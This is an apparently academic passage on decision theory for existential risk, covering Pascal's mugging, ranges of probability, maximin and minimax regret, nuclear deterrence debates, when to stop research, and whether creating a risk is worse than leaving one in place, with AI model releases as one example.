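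Enormous finite stakes can cause a different problem by letting very small probabilities decide everything. Hájek and Jackson retell a story by Nick Bostrom in which a mugger promises Pascal a thousand quadrillion happy days in return for his wallet. Pascal values the money in it at one happy day and puts the chance that the mugger is telling the truth at one in ten quadrillion. The expected gain is 100 happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

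Many people think this is absurd and want to treat such tiny probabilities as zero. Hájek and Jackson consider the matter unsettled because the proposed ways of doing this lead to new paradoxes. One critic argues that people who ignore small probabilities can accept a series of bets that is certain to lose them money.

Most serious comparisons of existential risk don't depend on tiny probabilities. *AI Risk Is Not a Pascal's Wager* points out that people who work on AI safety put the chance of human extinction within a decade at figures such as 10%, 20% or 50%, never one in a sextillion. These estimates may be wrong, but people reason about probabilities of that size every day.

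Even with finite stakes, knowing that the more probable prize is better may not settle a choice, because it may be unclear which prize is more probable. Duncan replaces infinite salvation with an arbitrarily large finite reward and finds that the choice between Christianity and atheism depends almost entirely on whether a god who saves only Christians is more likely than a god who saves only atheists. Scripture gives some evidence for the first god. But Duncan thinks it would be less unjust for a god to reward people who respected a lack of evidence than people who believed in spite of it, which counts in favour of the second. Duncan puts both probabilities at a small fraction of 1%. With so large a prize, the slightest difference between them would decide the choice, but Duncan doubts that anyone can tell which is higher.

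## Choosing when the probabilities are unknown

A stronger form of the both-sides objection is that existential risk cannot favour either option, because both carry some and nobody knows how much. This is better than arguing that neither risk is zero, because the ignorance is often real. According to *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk*, people assess the likelihood of nuclear war largely by intuition, and their estimates run from zero to certainty. Often they don't even know whether a proposed measure, such as cutting the number of warheads, would raise or lower the risk.

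But people who don't know the size of a risk can still know something useful about it. Stefánsson's *Catastrophic Risk* sorts dangers by how much people know about them. People can calculate the probability of an asteroid impact with good confidence. For some other dangers, they know only how the probability compares with other probabilities. For others still, they know only that a catastrophe is possible, and there may be some dangers that nobody has thought of. The objection gets stronger the less people know, but it succeeds only when they know very little.

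### Knowing only which risk is larger

When two options risk equally bad catastrophes and lead to equally good futures if no catastrophe happens, people need to know only which option is riskier. The choice is the same whether the risks are 20% and 10% or two in a billion and one in a billion.

People can sometimes rank options by risk without estimating any probabilities. Suppose one laboratory stores a virus that could kill everybody, and a government is considering a second store in another city. Every accident that could happen with one store could still happen with two, and the second store could have accidents of its own. Unless the second store makes the first one safer, the risk is higher with two, though nobody may be able to say whether that risk is one in a hundred or one in a million.

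Another method is to compare each risk with a simple game of chance. Stefánsson cites a claim by Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman that global warming has at least a 10% chance of catastrophic social and economic consequences. Anyone who accepts this claim thinks such a catastrophe is at least as likely as drawing the only yellow ball from an urn that also holds nine red ones. If they think another catastrophe is less likely than that draw, they can rank the two without assigning an exact probability to either.

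The order doesn't show how much people should give up for the safer option. A difference of ten percentage points in existential risk would justify enormous sacrifices, while one in a trillion might justify very little. The order may also not be enough to decide between options when one catastrophe is worse than the other, as in the dispute over nuclear deterrence below.

### Ranges of probability

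People often know more than which of two risks is larger, but not enough to give each a single probability. They can then use an imprecise probability, which is a range such as 10–20%. *‘We simply do not know’* calls this situation "bounded uncertainty". It starts from Knightian uncertainty, in which people can identify the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. When the uncertainty is bounded, they know that the probability lies within a range, but not where in that range.

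Even wide ranges of probability can be enough to choose between options. If the risk of acting is 5–20% and the risk of not acting is 0.1–1%, acting is at least five times as dangerous, wherever the true figures lie within those ranges.

Ranges of 1–20% for acting and 0.5–5% for not acting are harder to compare because they overlap. Acting is a fifth as dangerous as not acting if the true figures are 1% and 5%, but 40 times as dangerous if they are 20% and 0.5%. Comparing the midpoints, 10.5% and 2.75%, would replace each range with a single number that the evidence doesn't support. The evidence doesn't support treating the risks as equal either, since the ranges overlap because people know too little, as in complex cluelessness, and not because the evidence on the two sides is the same.

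Overlapping ranges can still give a clear answer if the same unknown affects both risks. Suppose that a country is choosing between two defence policies. The chance of a nuclear war is 20% under the first policy and 10% under the second, but nobody knows how likely a nuclear war would be to end humanity. Estimates run from 5% to 50%:

| Chance that a nuclear war would end humanity | Existential risk of the first policy | Existential risk of the second policy |
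|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 4% | 2% |
| 50% | 10% | 5% |

The first policy's risk ranges from 1% to 10% and the second's from 0.5% to 5%, so the ranges overlap between 1% and 5%. But the two policies can't both have a 3% risk, because a nuclear war would then have to be more deadly under one policy than under the other. Comparing the two risks at each possible value for how deadly a nuclear war would be shows that the second policy is always half as dangerous as the first.

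Options often share an unknown background risk. If one option has a 3% risk of its own and another has 1%, and both face the same independent background risk of somewhere between 1% and 30%, their total risks are about 4–32% and 2–31%. These ranges overlap almost completely, but the second option is safer at every level of background risk.

In Elster's example, the main unknown on one side is how the climate responds to greenhouse gases, and on the other it is how economies and governments respond to fuel cuts. Learning more about the first would reveal little about the second, so the two probability ranges might overlap without any hidden link between them.

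### Rules for overlapping ranges

The most permissive rule rejects an option only if another is better on every estimate within the ranges. It rejects the first defence policy. But if the risk of acting is 1–20%, the risk of not acting is 0.5–5%, and the two risks share no unknowns, it rejects neither, so people may choose on other grounds.

A more cautious rule, maxmin expected utility, comes from the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler. People using it calculate each option's expected value on the least favourable estimate, then choose the option with the highest result. When only existential risk is at stake, this means choosing the option whose highest estimated risk is lowest. Here that is not acting, because its risk is at most 5%, while the risk of acting could be 20%.

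Stefánsson considers this rule arguably too cautious and mentions an alternative that also takes account of the most favourable estimate. The idea of weighing the best case against the worst goes back to the economist Leonid Hurwicz, who in 1951, as *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) recounts, introduced a new rule for choosing when evidence is extremely sparse. A person's degree of pessimism is the weight they give to the worst case, and the best case gets the rest. With a pessimism of 60%, a range of 1–20% counts as:

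0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 1% = 12.4%

The range of 0.5–5% counts as 3.2%, so not acting ranks first again. It would rank first with any degree of pessimism, because both ends of its range are lower.

The weight matters when one range lies inside the other. Suppose that the risk of acting is 0.1–20% and the risk of not acting is 2–5%. Acting could turn out to be by far the safer option or by far the more dangerous one. The three rules now give different advice:

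| Rule | Acting 1–20%, not acting 0.5–5% | Acting 0.1–20%, not acting 2–5% |
|---|---|---|
| Reject only what is worse on every estimate | Either | Either |
| Maxmin expected utility | Not acting | Not acting |
| Weigh best and worst cases | Not acting | Acting if pessimism is below about 11%, otherwise not acting |

Each of the last two rules reduces to ordinary expected value when the range shrinks to a single number. The cautious rule, maxmin, has the awkward side effect of tending to favour whatever researchers have studied most. If new research narrowed the risk of acting from 1–20% to 1–4%, maxmin would switch to acting, because 4% is less than 5%. This might be the right response to better evidence, but a range can also stay wide simply because nobody has funded the research.

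Philosophers disagree about what justifies attention to the worst case. One possible basis is ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown probabilities. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that risk-avoidance provides a better basis for the precautionary principle. One such theory, Buchak's, gives extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble. But if the only possible outcomes are extinction and one good future, risk-avoidance doesn't settle the choice between options whose ranges of extinction risk overlap. The option with the lower risk ranks first however much extra weight extinction gets, and people don't know which option that is.

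### Maximin

Sometimes people can't even give a range of probabilities. Stefánsson thinks the existential risk from AI is arguably like this, since experts would admit that their figures are guesses. One rule for such cases is maximin, which compares options by their worst outcomes, so people only have to rank the outcomes.

Maximin is a poor rule for most decisions. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one option is worth 7 or 6, depending on circumstances, and another is worth 15 or 5. Someone following maximin would choose the first because its worst outcome is better, even if they knew that the second had a 99% chance of yielding 15.

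The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore restricts maximin to cases that meet four conditions, which he adapts from John Rawls:

1. People cannot know how likely the outcomes are, or their estimates are extremely insecure.
2. They care relatively little about doing better than the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

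Buying insurance fits these conditions well, because the premium is a small loss and the insured person avoids ruin. Gardiner thinks the controversy over climate precautions is about whether the conditions hold, for instance which outcomes are unacceptable, not about the rule itself. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) denies that Gardiner's principle matches people's intuitions about such central cases, and argues that a few precautionary practices from navigation together match them better.

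The fourth condition keeps fanciful disasters from triggering the rule. Hopster lists similar requirements from other writers, one of whom calls theirs the "anti-paranoia requirement". Without such a condition, maximin would have the same problem as Manson's catastrophe principle.

Even realistic dangers defeat maximin if extinction is the worst outcome on both sides. In this table, extinction is worth 0 and humanity's future is otherwise worth 100, or 105 if people act (the figures are invented):

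| | Only acting causes extinction | Only not acting causes extinction | Neither causes extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 0 | 105 | 105 |
| Do not act | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The worst outcome of each option is 0, so maximin ranks them equally, even if the evidence for the danger in the first column is a hundred times as strong as the evidence for the danger in the second. Gardiner's restricted rule doesn't apply, because neither option guarantees an acceptable minimum.

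If researchers showed that the danger of not acting was unrealistic, people could delete the second column. Not acting would then guarantee 100, while acting could still lead to 0, and giving up the extra 5 from acting would be a small loss. Not acting would be the maximin choice, and a sensible one. But whoever deleted the column would already have compared the two dangers.

### Minimax regret

Under the minimax regret rule, people choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The regret of an outcome is the difference between its value and the best value that any option could have produced in the same circumstances. People need to assign values to the outcomes, not just rank them, but they don't need probabilities.

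The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the rule with an example from Hansson about a dying lake. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, but it would harm animals that drink the water. Some scientists think that the lake will die without the treatment and recover with it. Others think that it will recover anyway, and others again that it will die whatever people do. If the death of the lake is worth −12 and the harm to the animals −5, the values are:

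| | Treatment saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 | 5 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | 7 |

Under minimax regret, the treatment is the better choice, because adding iron acetate for nothing loses 5, while failing to add it when it would have saved the lake loses 7. Under maximin, doing nothing is better, because its worst outcome is −12 and the treatment's is −17. Hansson considers doing nothing the properly precautionary choice, but Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to the benefits people forgo.

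In the extinction table, minimax regret does break the tie. If acting causes extinction, the person loses the 100 they would have had by not acting, and if not acting causes extinction, they lose the 105 they would have had by acting. The largest regret is smaller for acting, so the rule recommends acting.

However, the recommendation depends only on the extra 5, not on the two existential risks. If acting made the future slightly worse instead of slightly better, the rule would recommend not acting. If it made no difference, there would be another tie. Under expected value, a 5% benefit justifies raising the existential risk from 2% to at most 6.7%. Minimax regret has no such limit, because it doesn't use the probability of each column.

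Choosing by ordinary benefits may be reasonable if people know nothing about which danger is more likely, since they then have no other basis for choosing. The both-sides objection comes closest to succeeding in this case. But anyone with even weak evidence that one danger is more likely should not use a rule that ignores it.

### Nuclear deterrence

In 1980 the philosopher Gregory Kavka analysed a choice in which people know which option is more likely to end in disaster, but the disasters are not equally bad. He asked whether a superpower such as the United States should practise nuclear deterrence, which means threatening nuclear retaliation to prevent an attack. Kavka described deterrence as carrying a smaller risk of a worse disaster, nuclear war, and unilateral nuclear disarmament as carrying a greater risk of a less severe one, domination by the rival superpower.

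Kavka argued that neither expected value nor maximin could very plausibly guide the choice of whether to disarm. Expected value requires numerical estimates, but he assumed "two-dimensional uncertainty", in which the person choosing has no reliable estimates of the probabilities or values but is confident about the order of each. Maximin ignores the probabilities altogether. If domination is the worst that can follow disarmament, maximin favours disarming even when domination is almost certain and nuclear war very unlikely. If nuclear war could follow either choice, the two options tie.

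Kavka proposed a Disaster Avoidance Principle instead, which McMahan (1986) quotes and criticises in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*. Under this principle, when choosing between potential disasters under two-dimensional uncertainty, it is rational to pick the option that "minimizes the probability of disaster occurrence". Kavka believed that deterrence had the better chance of avoiding both war and domination, so he concluded that deterrence was permissible from a utilitarian point of view, which judges policies by their effects on everyone's welfare.

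Kavka also recognised that if nuclear war is likely under deterrence, there is little hope of avoiding disaster altogether, and making the disaster as small as possible becomes more important. He thought the probability of war was low enough for his principle to apply.

McMahan's most interesting objection is that the order of the risks may not show which option is more likely to avoid disaster. Kavka's case rests on the assumption that war under deterrence is less likely than domination after disarmament. But each policy could lead to either disaster, so there are four probabilities to consider. If war after disarmament is less likely than domination under deterrence, the totals could come out either way. Both of these cases fit Kavka's assumption, and the four probabilities have the same order in each (the figures are invented):

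| | War under deterrence | Domination under deterrence | War after disarmament | Domination after disarmament | Total under deterrence | Total after disarmament |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 2% | 1% | 0.5% | 10% | 3% | 10.5% |
| Case 2 | 5% | 4% | 0.5% | 6% | 9% | 6.5% |

Kavka's principle favours deterrence in case 1 and disarmament in case 2. A person who knows only the order can't tell which case they are in, so they can't apply the principle.

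McMahan also disputed Kavka's view of the facts. He thought the risk of nuclear war under deterrence was significant because false alarms were frequent, each side was building weapons suited to a first strike, and the threats kept up fear and hatred. A disarmed United States would not be a target of a pre-emptive attack and could not start a war by accident. He accepted that the Soviet Union might then try nuclear blackmail, but argued that this could provoke the United States to rearm and other countries to build nuclear weapons, and that the Soviet Union would still have to control a large and hostile population.

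His own principle gives more weight to how bad the disasters are. One policy is better than another if it makes a very bad outcome less likely, even if it also makes a significantly less bad outcome more likely. This holds as long as the increase is not significantly greater than the decrease and other bad effects do not outweigh the gain. In case 2, the principle supports disarmament, which cuts the risk of war by 4.5 percentage points and raises the risk of domination by 2. It does not support disarmament in case 1, where the risk of war falls by only 1.5 points and the risk of domination rises by 9.

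This principle needs more information than Kavka's, since the order of four probabilities is not enough to compare the size of two changes. It is also rather cautious about trading one disaster for another. In case 1, disarmament has the smaller expected loss if war is more than six times as bad as domination. War could be far worse than that, relative to domination, if it might end humanity and the domination would not last.

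McMahan thought it far more important that future generations exist than that they escape Soviet domination, and his argument depends on this difference. When he wrote the essay in 1983, most scientists thought a nuclear war was unlikely to cause extinction. He later added that research on nuclear winter had strengthened his case. Kavka's principle counts both extinction and Soviet domination simply as disasters, so it can recommend the option with the higher existential risk. The principle would be easier to defend if Soviet domination meant a permanent worldwide dictatorship, because both disasters would then be existential.

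McMahan thought a much smaller arsenal, just large enough to deter a nuclear attack, might be better than either disarming unilaterally or keeping a large arsenal. He also admitted that if domination were almost certain after disarmament, it might be rational to prefer deterrence.

A policy that meets Kavka's requirement of a low probability of war over ten years may fail it over a century. In *Nuclear Weapons and Intergenerational Exploitation*, Rendall (2007) considers 1% a year a plausible estimate of the risk of nuclear war during the Cold War. At that rate, the cumulative risk passes 50% after 69 years. Rendall concludes that deterrence benefits each generation until a war breaks out, and later generations then suffer the consequences. He doesn't recommend immediate abolition, because countries might race to rearm in a crisis and make a catastrophic war more likely. He suggests that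 Russia and the United States could each cut their arsenals to about 200 warheads.

Another critic, Douglas Lackey, argued that threatening something as terrible as nuclear retaliation is justified only if people are nearly certain that the threat will work. Kavka replies in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* that the acceptable risk of failure also depends on how bad the attack the threat is meant to prevent would be, so people may not need to be nearly certain. This is a fair use of the both-sides objection, because Lackey considers only what happens if deterrence fails and leaves out what might happen without it. The reply doesn't show that deterrence is the safer policy, and Kavka still has to weigh the costs, benefits and probabilities.

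### When to stop investigating

People who can't tell which option is safer may want to wait for better evidence. Stefánsson notes that if the drawbacks of waiting are too great, they can look for an option that lets them change course later. Both responses are also sensible when people suspect there may be a catastrophe nobody has thought of, a situation for which he finds no agreed rule of choice.

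Decision makers need some way of deciding when to stop gathering evidence. Munthe (2019), in *The Black Hole Challenge*, points out that every real decision involves a knowledge gap, meaning that people lack some of the facts they need to judge their options. With ordinary risks, institutions often decide by convention how much evidence is enough. A drug regulator, for example, sets a standard of evidence and decides once a drug's maker has met it. The exact standard may be somewhat arbitrary, but at some point reaching a decision matters more than being more certain about it.

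The harm from an existential risk would be so great that it is hard to see what could matter more than being sure about it. One more study always seems worth doing, and so does the next. Each existential risk then acts like a black hole, drawing in all the time and money that could have gone to anything else. Munthe's challenge is to justify a limit on this spending without denying that existential risks are urgent.

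He starts with what he calls the price of precaution. Suppose a new crop would reduce pesticide use but might damage ecosystems. Studying it for another ten years would cost money, the field trials might themselves do harm, and farmers would keep spraying in the meantime. The question is how much expense and harm to accept for the sake of precaution.

One way to limit it is to look for a "good enough" option. Munthe imagines ten options for the crop, from using it at once to never using it, with increasing amounts of research in between. If the middle option is good enough, doing less research is irresponsible and doing more is much harder to justify. But it is hard to say what makes an option good enough. An option can't qualify just because it is a compromise between the extremes. If people already live to 300 and a risky technology might extend that to 400 or 500, every option is more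 than good enough, whereas if the figures are 30, 40 and 50, none is. A compromise would also fail as soon as one of the options involved an existential risk, because stakes that high would shift the middle towards unlimited research.

Munthe therefore prefers an absolute standard. In his view, people shouldn't have to give up clean drinking water or the fight against antibiotic resistance to fund every conceivable defence against extinction. He admits that nobody has yet worked out where to set such a standard.

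The second approach is practical. Munthe observes that people are reluctant to begin a huge project with no clear end, and equally reluctant to abandon one they have begun. If they set end points and exit points in advance, they are more likely to start investigating an existential risk and less likely to let the investigation consume everything. He finds this approach slightly more promising than the first because the limits can be a little arbitrary as long as they are reasonably well placed.

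The challenge is less severe when not acting is dangerous too, because delay then adds to existential risk as well as costing money. Suppose the risk of acting is either 1% or 9%, with equal probability, and the risk of not acting is 4%. Without further research people should not act, since the average risk of acting is 5%. If research could reveal the true figure, they would act if it was 1% and hold back if it was 9%. Their average risk would then be 2.5%, which is 1.5 percentage points lower than if they did not act. If each year of delay adds 0.1 percentage points of risk, the research is worth doing if it takes less than 15 years.

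If the risk of not acting were only 0.5%, the same research would be useless for this choice, because people would decide not to act whatever the result. Munthe says such calculations can show that some knowledge gaps are harmless but leave most of them unresolved. The example depends on knowing that 1% and 9% are equally likely. Still, people who have only ranges can ask whether any result they might realistically get would change their choice, and they can stop researching if none would.

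Competition for money among existential risks also limits how much should be spent on any one of them, at least if the stakes are finite. Money spent on a tenth study of asteroids might reduce existential risk more if it went to pandemic research. This does not limit total spending on existential risks, so Munthe's question about how much of everything else to give up remains.

An exit point has to include a decision about what to do if the ranges still overlap when time runs out. Otherwise, people will probably extend the investigation, and each extension is more time without acting, with whatever risk that carries.

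## Whether causing a risk is worse than leaving one in place

So far, the comparison has counted a 1% chance of existential catastrophe the same whether people create it by acting or leave it in place by not acting. Many moral philosophers would object. *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (Unruh, 2023) describes a widely held view that, other things being equal, people have more reason to avoid harming others than to avoid letting them come to harm. If this is also true of risks, someone could agree that acting is safer and still oppose it.

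### Doing harm and allowing it

James Rachels made the best-known argument against the distinction between doing and allowing harm by comparing two cases, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* recounts. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to drown his cousin too, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him drown. Rachels thinks that Jones behaves just as badly as Smith, and concludes that killing is not in itself worse than letting die.

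Warren Quinn answers that the distinction is about what can justify a harm, not how much blame it deserves. In his view, people's right not to be harmed is stronger than their right to be helped, so overriding it requires a stronger justification. Neither Smith nor Jones has any justification, so comparing their cases can't reveal the difference.

A case from Frances Kamm suggests that causing harm is at least slightly worse than allowing it. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander could divert it onto another track. Many people think the bystander may divert it if there is one person on the other track. But Kamm says the bystander must leave the trolley alone if there are five people there too, although the number of deaths would be the same. By the same reasoning, if acting and not acting each carried a 3% existential risk, people should not act.

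The distinction also affects how much a rival's behaviour matters. Suppose an SS officer, Franz, tortures a prisoner to death, and his colleague Hans would have done the same if Franz had stayed at home. Franz has still killed the prisoner, and Hans's readiness does not excuse him. In the earlier example of a country that could build a dangerous new weapon, the only risk of holding back was what a rival might do. Someone who accepts the asymmetry can say that the rival would be responsible for that risk, and that the country should worry more about the risk from its own weapon.

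### Consent and fairness

Another reason to object to created risks is that the people exposed may not have agreed to them. Häggström imagines a passenger in a taxi with two close family members as it approaches a canal bridge that has begun to lift. The driver asks whether to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, so any sane passenger would say no.

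Häggström wrote this in August 2025, when OpenAI was about to release its model GPT-5, and compares the driver with Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. The possible benefits of GPT-5 were far greater than five minutes saved, but Häggström thinks three other differences make Altman's duty of restraint stronger than the driver's. Nobody has a reliable figure for the risk from a new AI model, eight billion lives are at stake instead of four, and Altman, unlike the driver, did not ask.

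The example shows that a small benefit can't justify a 1% risk of death, but people who compare expected values already agree with that. It doesn't test whether causing a risk is worse than leaving one in place, because waiting for the bridge is almost perfectly safe. Suppose a fire is spreading towards the queue of cars, and everyone who waits has a 3% chance of dying. The driver would still be creating a risk by jumping, but most passengers would probably tell him to jump.

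Eight billion people can't be asked in the same way. Häggström points out that if each of them had a veto, no project that affects many people could go ahead. Hansson thinks that anything less than a veto should not be called informed consent, because it leaves people with no right to opt out. Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. Such a vote would weaken the complaint that a few people imposed a danger on everybody else. But voters could also decide that the danger of not acting is worse, and they would need estimates of both risks to decide well.

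Created risks can be unfair. Holbrook and Briggle (2013) note in *Knowing and acting* that fossil fuel companies get the benefits of higher production without bearing the full burden of the pollution. An existential catastrophe would kill the owners of the company responsible along with everybody else, so the danger is shared more evenly, but the gains may still be shared unequally. If a technology has a 1% chance of ending humanity and would otherwise make its owners very rich, most people face the same risk as the owners for a much smaller reward. This objection is weaker if the technology mainly protects against another existential risk, because everyone shares that benefit.

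### The case against the asymmetry

Leaving a danger in place can be as deliberate as creating one. A government that studies an asteroid defence and its cost, then votes against it, has chosen a policy. The distinction between doing and allowing also differs from the distinction between action and inaction. An actor can ruin a performance by staying at home, and a donor can let a child starve by cancelling a regular payment. Some existential risks are hard to classify as either caused or allowed. A country that keeps its nuclear weapons ready to fire is leaving an old danger in place, but it created that danger and its own crews maintain it every day.

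The victims of an existential catastrophe would lose just as much whether people caused it or failed to prevent it. In *The Price of Precaution*, Munthe (2015) raises the danger that people could halt a technology that would have prevented some other disaster.

The preference for leaving things alone may be a bias. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) define status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the present state. They cite a survey of two groups of electricity customers in California, one with a much more reliable supply than the other. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with the more reliable supply, 60.2% chose to keep it, and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service the other group had. In the other group, 58.3% preferred their own service, and 5.8% preferred the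 more reliable one. People's needs are unlikely to have matched their existing supply so closely by chance.

Bostrom and Ord also mention omission bias, which leads people to prefer harm from inaction to lesser harm from action. Someone who leaves a 3% existential risk in place to avoid creating a 1% risk might have this bias, or might have concluded after reflection that causing a risk is worse than leaving one in place. Even that person may find it difficult to tell which.

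### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord propose a test to help detect status quo bias. It applies to anything that people could increase or decrease, such as human intelligence, which is their main example:

1. Somebody judges that changing the quantity in one direction would have bad consequences overall.
2. Ask them about a change in the opposite direction.
3. If they think that would be bad too, they must explain why neither change could improve on the present level.
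4. If they can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

The reasoning is that a quantity can usually take many values, and very few of them are better than the values just above and below them. It would be a coincidence if the present value were one of those few.

Suppose a country has 4,000 nuclear warheads and somebody proposes cutting them to 3,500. A minister objects that a smaller arsenal might tempt a rival to attack, raising the risk of a war that ends humanity. To check for status quo bias, we can ask the minister whether 4,500 would be safer. If the minister says yes, there is no sign of bias, but the minister now has a reason to support building more. If the minister says 4,500 would also be more dangerous, they have to explain why 4,000 is safer than either.

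There may be a good explanation. Perhaps the rival also has 4,000 warheads, and any imbalance would make one side nervous. Or the change itself may be dangerous, because crews would have to move and dismantle hundreds of warheads. Bostrom and Ord accept that the difficulty of switching can justify keeping things as they are, and give the example of the United States keeping its old units of measurement. But the switch happens only once, while its benefits can be permanent. If dismantling the warheads added 0.1 percentage points of existential risk and the smaller arsenal then removed 0.01 points a year, the cut would offset the added risk after ten years.

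The minister might also say that nobody knows what a cut would do. Bostrom and Ord reply that the result could be better than expected as well as worse, so uncertainty favours the present level only if the expected losses exceed the expected gains. The minister would have to compare the two risks to find out whether they do.

Bostrom and Ord's second version, the double reversal test, is meant to take account of transition costs and uncertainty. In their example, a poison that nobody can remove gets into the water supply and will cause mild brain damage. Scientists have a safe therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to offset the damage, and people should surely take it. Years later, the poison is about to disappear, which will leave everyone cleverer than before the poisoning. Nobody would add more poison to prevent this. But the result is the same as if people had taken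 the therapy without any poison, so there is a strong case for taking it in that case too.

A believer in the asymmetry can answer that adding poison would do harm, while refusing the therapy would only pass up a benefit. Bostrom and Ord allow that the two situations may differ in such ways, and say that their tests address only judgements about consequences. The tests can therefore show that someone overestimates the danger of change, but they can't refute someone who estimates both risks correctly and thinks it is wrong to create one.

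The tests have other limits. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that the simple version is less decisive about very large changes, because a wide range is more likely to contain the best value. Many existential choices involve changes this large, such as abolishing nuclear weapons. Others are yes-or-no choices with no quantity to vary. Clarke (2016) also argues, in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord recognise.

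A different reply is that preferring the status quo can be rational. *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (Nebel 2015) draws on the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who held that people have reason to preserve existing valuable things even if they could replace them with something equally good or better. In the Bible, Job loses his children and later has ten more, but the new children do not make up for the loss. On this view, someone could oppose both raising and lowering human intelligence because either would damage existing ways of life.

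Nebel's argument gives little support to inaction when both options might end humanity. Humanity already exists and is valuable, so anyone who wants to preserve it should choose the option that gives it the better chance of surviving. The argument matters more when one option would keep people alive but transform them or their culture.

### Who has to prove what

A rule can favour action or inaction without implying anything about the moral difference between them. The Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) records that the Wingspread Statement puts the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity, not on the public. Max More, in *The Proactionary Principle*, puts it on those who propose restrictions. He developed this principle from discussions at a 2004 summit as an alternative to precautionary principles, which he thinks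 lead people to assume the worst about new technology and overlook the harm that restrictions do.

Suppose the risk of acting is between 0.5% and 4%, and the risk of not acting is between 1% and 3%. Nobody can prove that either option is safer. On the same evidence, the activity has to wait under the Wingspread rule but goes ahead under More's, because the two rules put the burden of proof on different sides.

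Parts of both rules also fit badly with a one-sided burden of proof. The Wingspread Statement requires people to examine inaction, which could turn out to be the more dangerous option. More would treat technological and natural risks on the same basis, yet he asks for proof only from those who would restrict technology. He would also give proven threats precedence over hypothetical ones. No technology has ever caused human extinction, so this rule would always rank the danger of extinction from a new invention below proven threats that are far less serious.

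There can be practical reasons to put the burden of proof on one side. Developers often know more about their product than anyone else and have more money to test it. Häggström thinks AI companies should have to show convincingly, before they release a model, that its existential risk is small. This is a reasonable demand for evidence about the risk of acting. But anyone who claims that holding the model back would be more dangerous should have to support that claim too, and putting the burden on one party tends to excuse the other from giving evidence.

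### Giving created risks extra weight

A calculation can include the asymmetry by counting a created risk k times as much as an equal risk left in place. If k is 1, the two count the same.

Suppose that acting would create a 1% existential risk and remove a 3% risk that is already there. The comparison is then between k × 1% and 3%. If k is 2, acting counts as 2% and is still the better option. If k is 3, the two options tie, and if k is 5, acting counts as 5% and people should not act. In general, acting is better as long as k is less than the risk of not acting divided by the risk of acting:

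| Risk of acting | Risk of not acting | Acting is better if k is |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | Below 30 |
| 1% | 3% | Below 3 |
| 1% | 1.5% | Below 1.5 |
| 3% | 1% | Below one third |

Two people who both set k at 2 would disagree about the third row only if they disagreed about the risks. A person who has chosen k still needs estimates of both risks to decide what to do.

The extra weight, k, should apply only to the part of the risk that people create. If the 1% risk from acting consists of a new danger of 0.6% and 0.4% left over from the old one, acting is better than leaving the 3% risk in place when 0.6k + 0.4 is less than 3, which means k is below about 4.3.

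It is unclear how large k should be. *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument, and altruistic longtermism* describes a moderate view on which it is wrong to kill one person to save three, but permissible to kill one to save billions. This implies a k of at least 3, so a person who used the same weight for existential risks would not favour causing a 1% risk even to remove a 3% one.

A person killed to save three others gains nothing from the rescue, but when the same people face both existential risks, acting cuts each person's chance of dying in a catastrophe from 3% to 1%. This is more like an operation that is less dangerous than the disease, so there is much less reason for a high k. The reason for a high k applies again if the new danger would fall on people alive today and the old one would not strike for two hundred years.

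Munthe describes a related view, on which a harm weighs more than a benefit of the same size. Its effect here depends on how people describe removing the 3% risk. If they call it a benefit, only the created risk gets extra weight, as it does with k. If they call it avoiding a harm, both risks get the same extra weight, so the weighting doesn't affect the comparison.

### An absolute ban

The sizes of the risks stop mattering only if k is infinite, which means nobody may create any existential risk, whatever it would prevent. Such a ban avoids the contradiction in Manson's catastrophe principle, because it forbids people to create a danger but allows them to leave one in place. It would also defeat the both-sides objection, since only created risks would count.

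However, the ban would forbid a defence that had one chance in a billion of ending humanity, even if there was a 50% chance of extinction without it. It would forbid that defence just as firmly as an experiment with a 20% risk. Häggström thinks the leading AI companies are acting impermissibly, but even he would not object to a model with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of ending civilisation, which he considers lower than the risk of starting a global catastrophe by crossing a street. If the chance were one in a million, the model would kill 8,000 people on average. Häggström gives this figure serious weight but is not prepared to forbid the release on that basis alone.

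Taken seriously, an absolute ban would rule out ordinary life. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The paralysis argument*, reach a similar conclusion from much weaker constraints on doing harm. *The Paralysis of Deontology* (2021) quotes their reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Reasons against doing harm are weightier than reasons to do good.
2. Almost everything a person does will indirectly cause many harms in the long run.
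3. Nobody has more reason to expect that the indirect benefits will outnumber these harms than the reverse.
4. People should therefore do as little as possible.

MacAskill and Mogensen find this absurd and treat it as a problem for the constraints. The problem arises for any k above 1. In Greaves's example of helping somebody across a road, helping might cause a distant catastrophe or prevent one, each with the same tiny probability p. These possibilities cancel out if k is 1, but if k is 2 they count as 2p against helping and p in favour, so there is a net reason not to help.

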